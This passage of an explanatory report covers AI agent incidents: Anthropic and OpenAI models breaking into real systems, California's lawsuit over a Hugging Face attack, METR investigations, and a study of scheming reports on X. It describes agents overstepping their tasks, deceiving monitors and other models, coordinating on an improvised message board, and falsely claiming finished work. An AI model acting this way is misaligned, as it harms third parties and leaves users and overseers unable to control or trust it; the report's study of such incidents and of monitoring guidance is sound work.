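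Alignment testing also has gaps. Anthropic audits its models' behaviour before release, much as the EU code recommends, but the audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. They have since added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time, which is often enough that containment remains necessary.

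### Investigators and California's lawsuit

The companies supplied most of the evidence about these incidents and controlled who else could see it. OpenAI invited METR in, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. According to the news site The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

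The worry that security agencies' secrecy shuts out alignment researchers therefore remains largely untested. The barrier in these cases was commercial, as OpenAI removed some details to protect its intellectual property and limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning METR could quote directly. Nobody outside government knows whether an intelligence agency holds similar records from its own tests.

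On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

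Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on these allegations. The June alert could matter to whether the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI's own responders had linked the alert to agents using an improvised message board.

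OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The comparison with other laboratories has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that OpenAI kept testing after it had been warned.

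Bonta's complaint doesn't separate security from alignment. Boone quotes a passage accusing OpenAI of developing models that ignore instructions, cheat, deceive their monitors and attack third parties. A court that accepted this could order changes to how OpenAI trains and tests its models, which no cyber agency has the power to do. The lawsuit could also make companies more reluctant to publish their failures, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it. METR had a similar concern, and acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some editorial decisions in its report.

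### Counting misbehaviour outside the laboratory

Security guidance is best placed to catch the break-ins, because they involved unauthorised access. Judging what it misses requires looking at ordinary use, where the evidence is much poorer.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, gathered more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions with AI systems that people had shared on the social network X. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that it considered related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its user doesn't share. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing public interest therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

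Many of these cases involved no breach of a computer system. Common Dreams, an American news site, describes a coding assistant that lied to another company's model to get it to transcribe a video. Other users reported agents that pretended to have finished tasks they couldn't do.

The 698 incidents amount to about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this figure doesn't measure how often AI systems behave this way, because people choose which conversations to post and are more likely to post startling ones. Someone can also crop a transcript or leave out the instruction that prompted the behaviour. The rise may partly reflect greater use of agents, which the comparison with posts about scheming doesn't measure. The count also misses successful deception, because users don't report deception they haven't noticed.

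The technology writer Bordoloi objects that the study relies on language where it should rely on data, although he grants some truth in the findings. He has a point about the word "scheming", which suggests a plan. An agent that falsely reports that it has finished a job may have learned only that such reports earn approval. The result is the same for the user, but a developer would need to know whether the agent had a plan before trying to correct it.

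A narrower catalogue, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has a much smaller total of 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, agents combined deception with going beyond the task. METR collected documented cases instead of searching social media, so its total is no better as an estimate of frequency. The cases do suggest that agents behave this way, even if one discounts most of the posts on X.

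Some of the May guidance would help with these cases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to flag differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does, and to check its outputs against several sources. A company with a security team could use those measures to catch an agent that falsely claims to have tested a program. A freelance programmer who uses the same agent at home probably has neither independent logs nor anyone to review them, so she depends much more on how the developer trained the agent.
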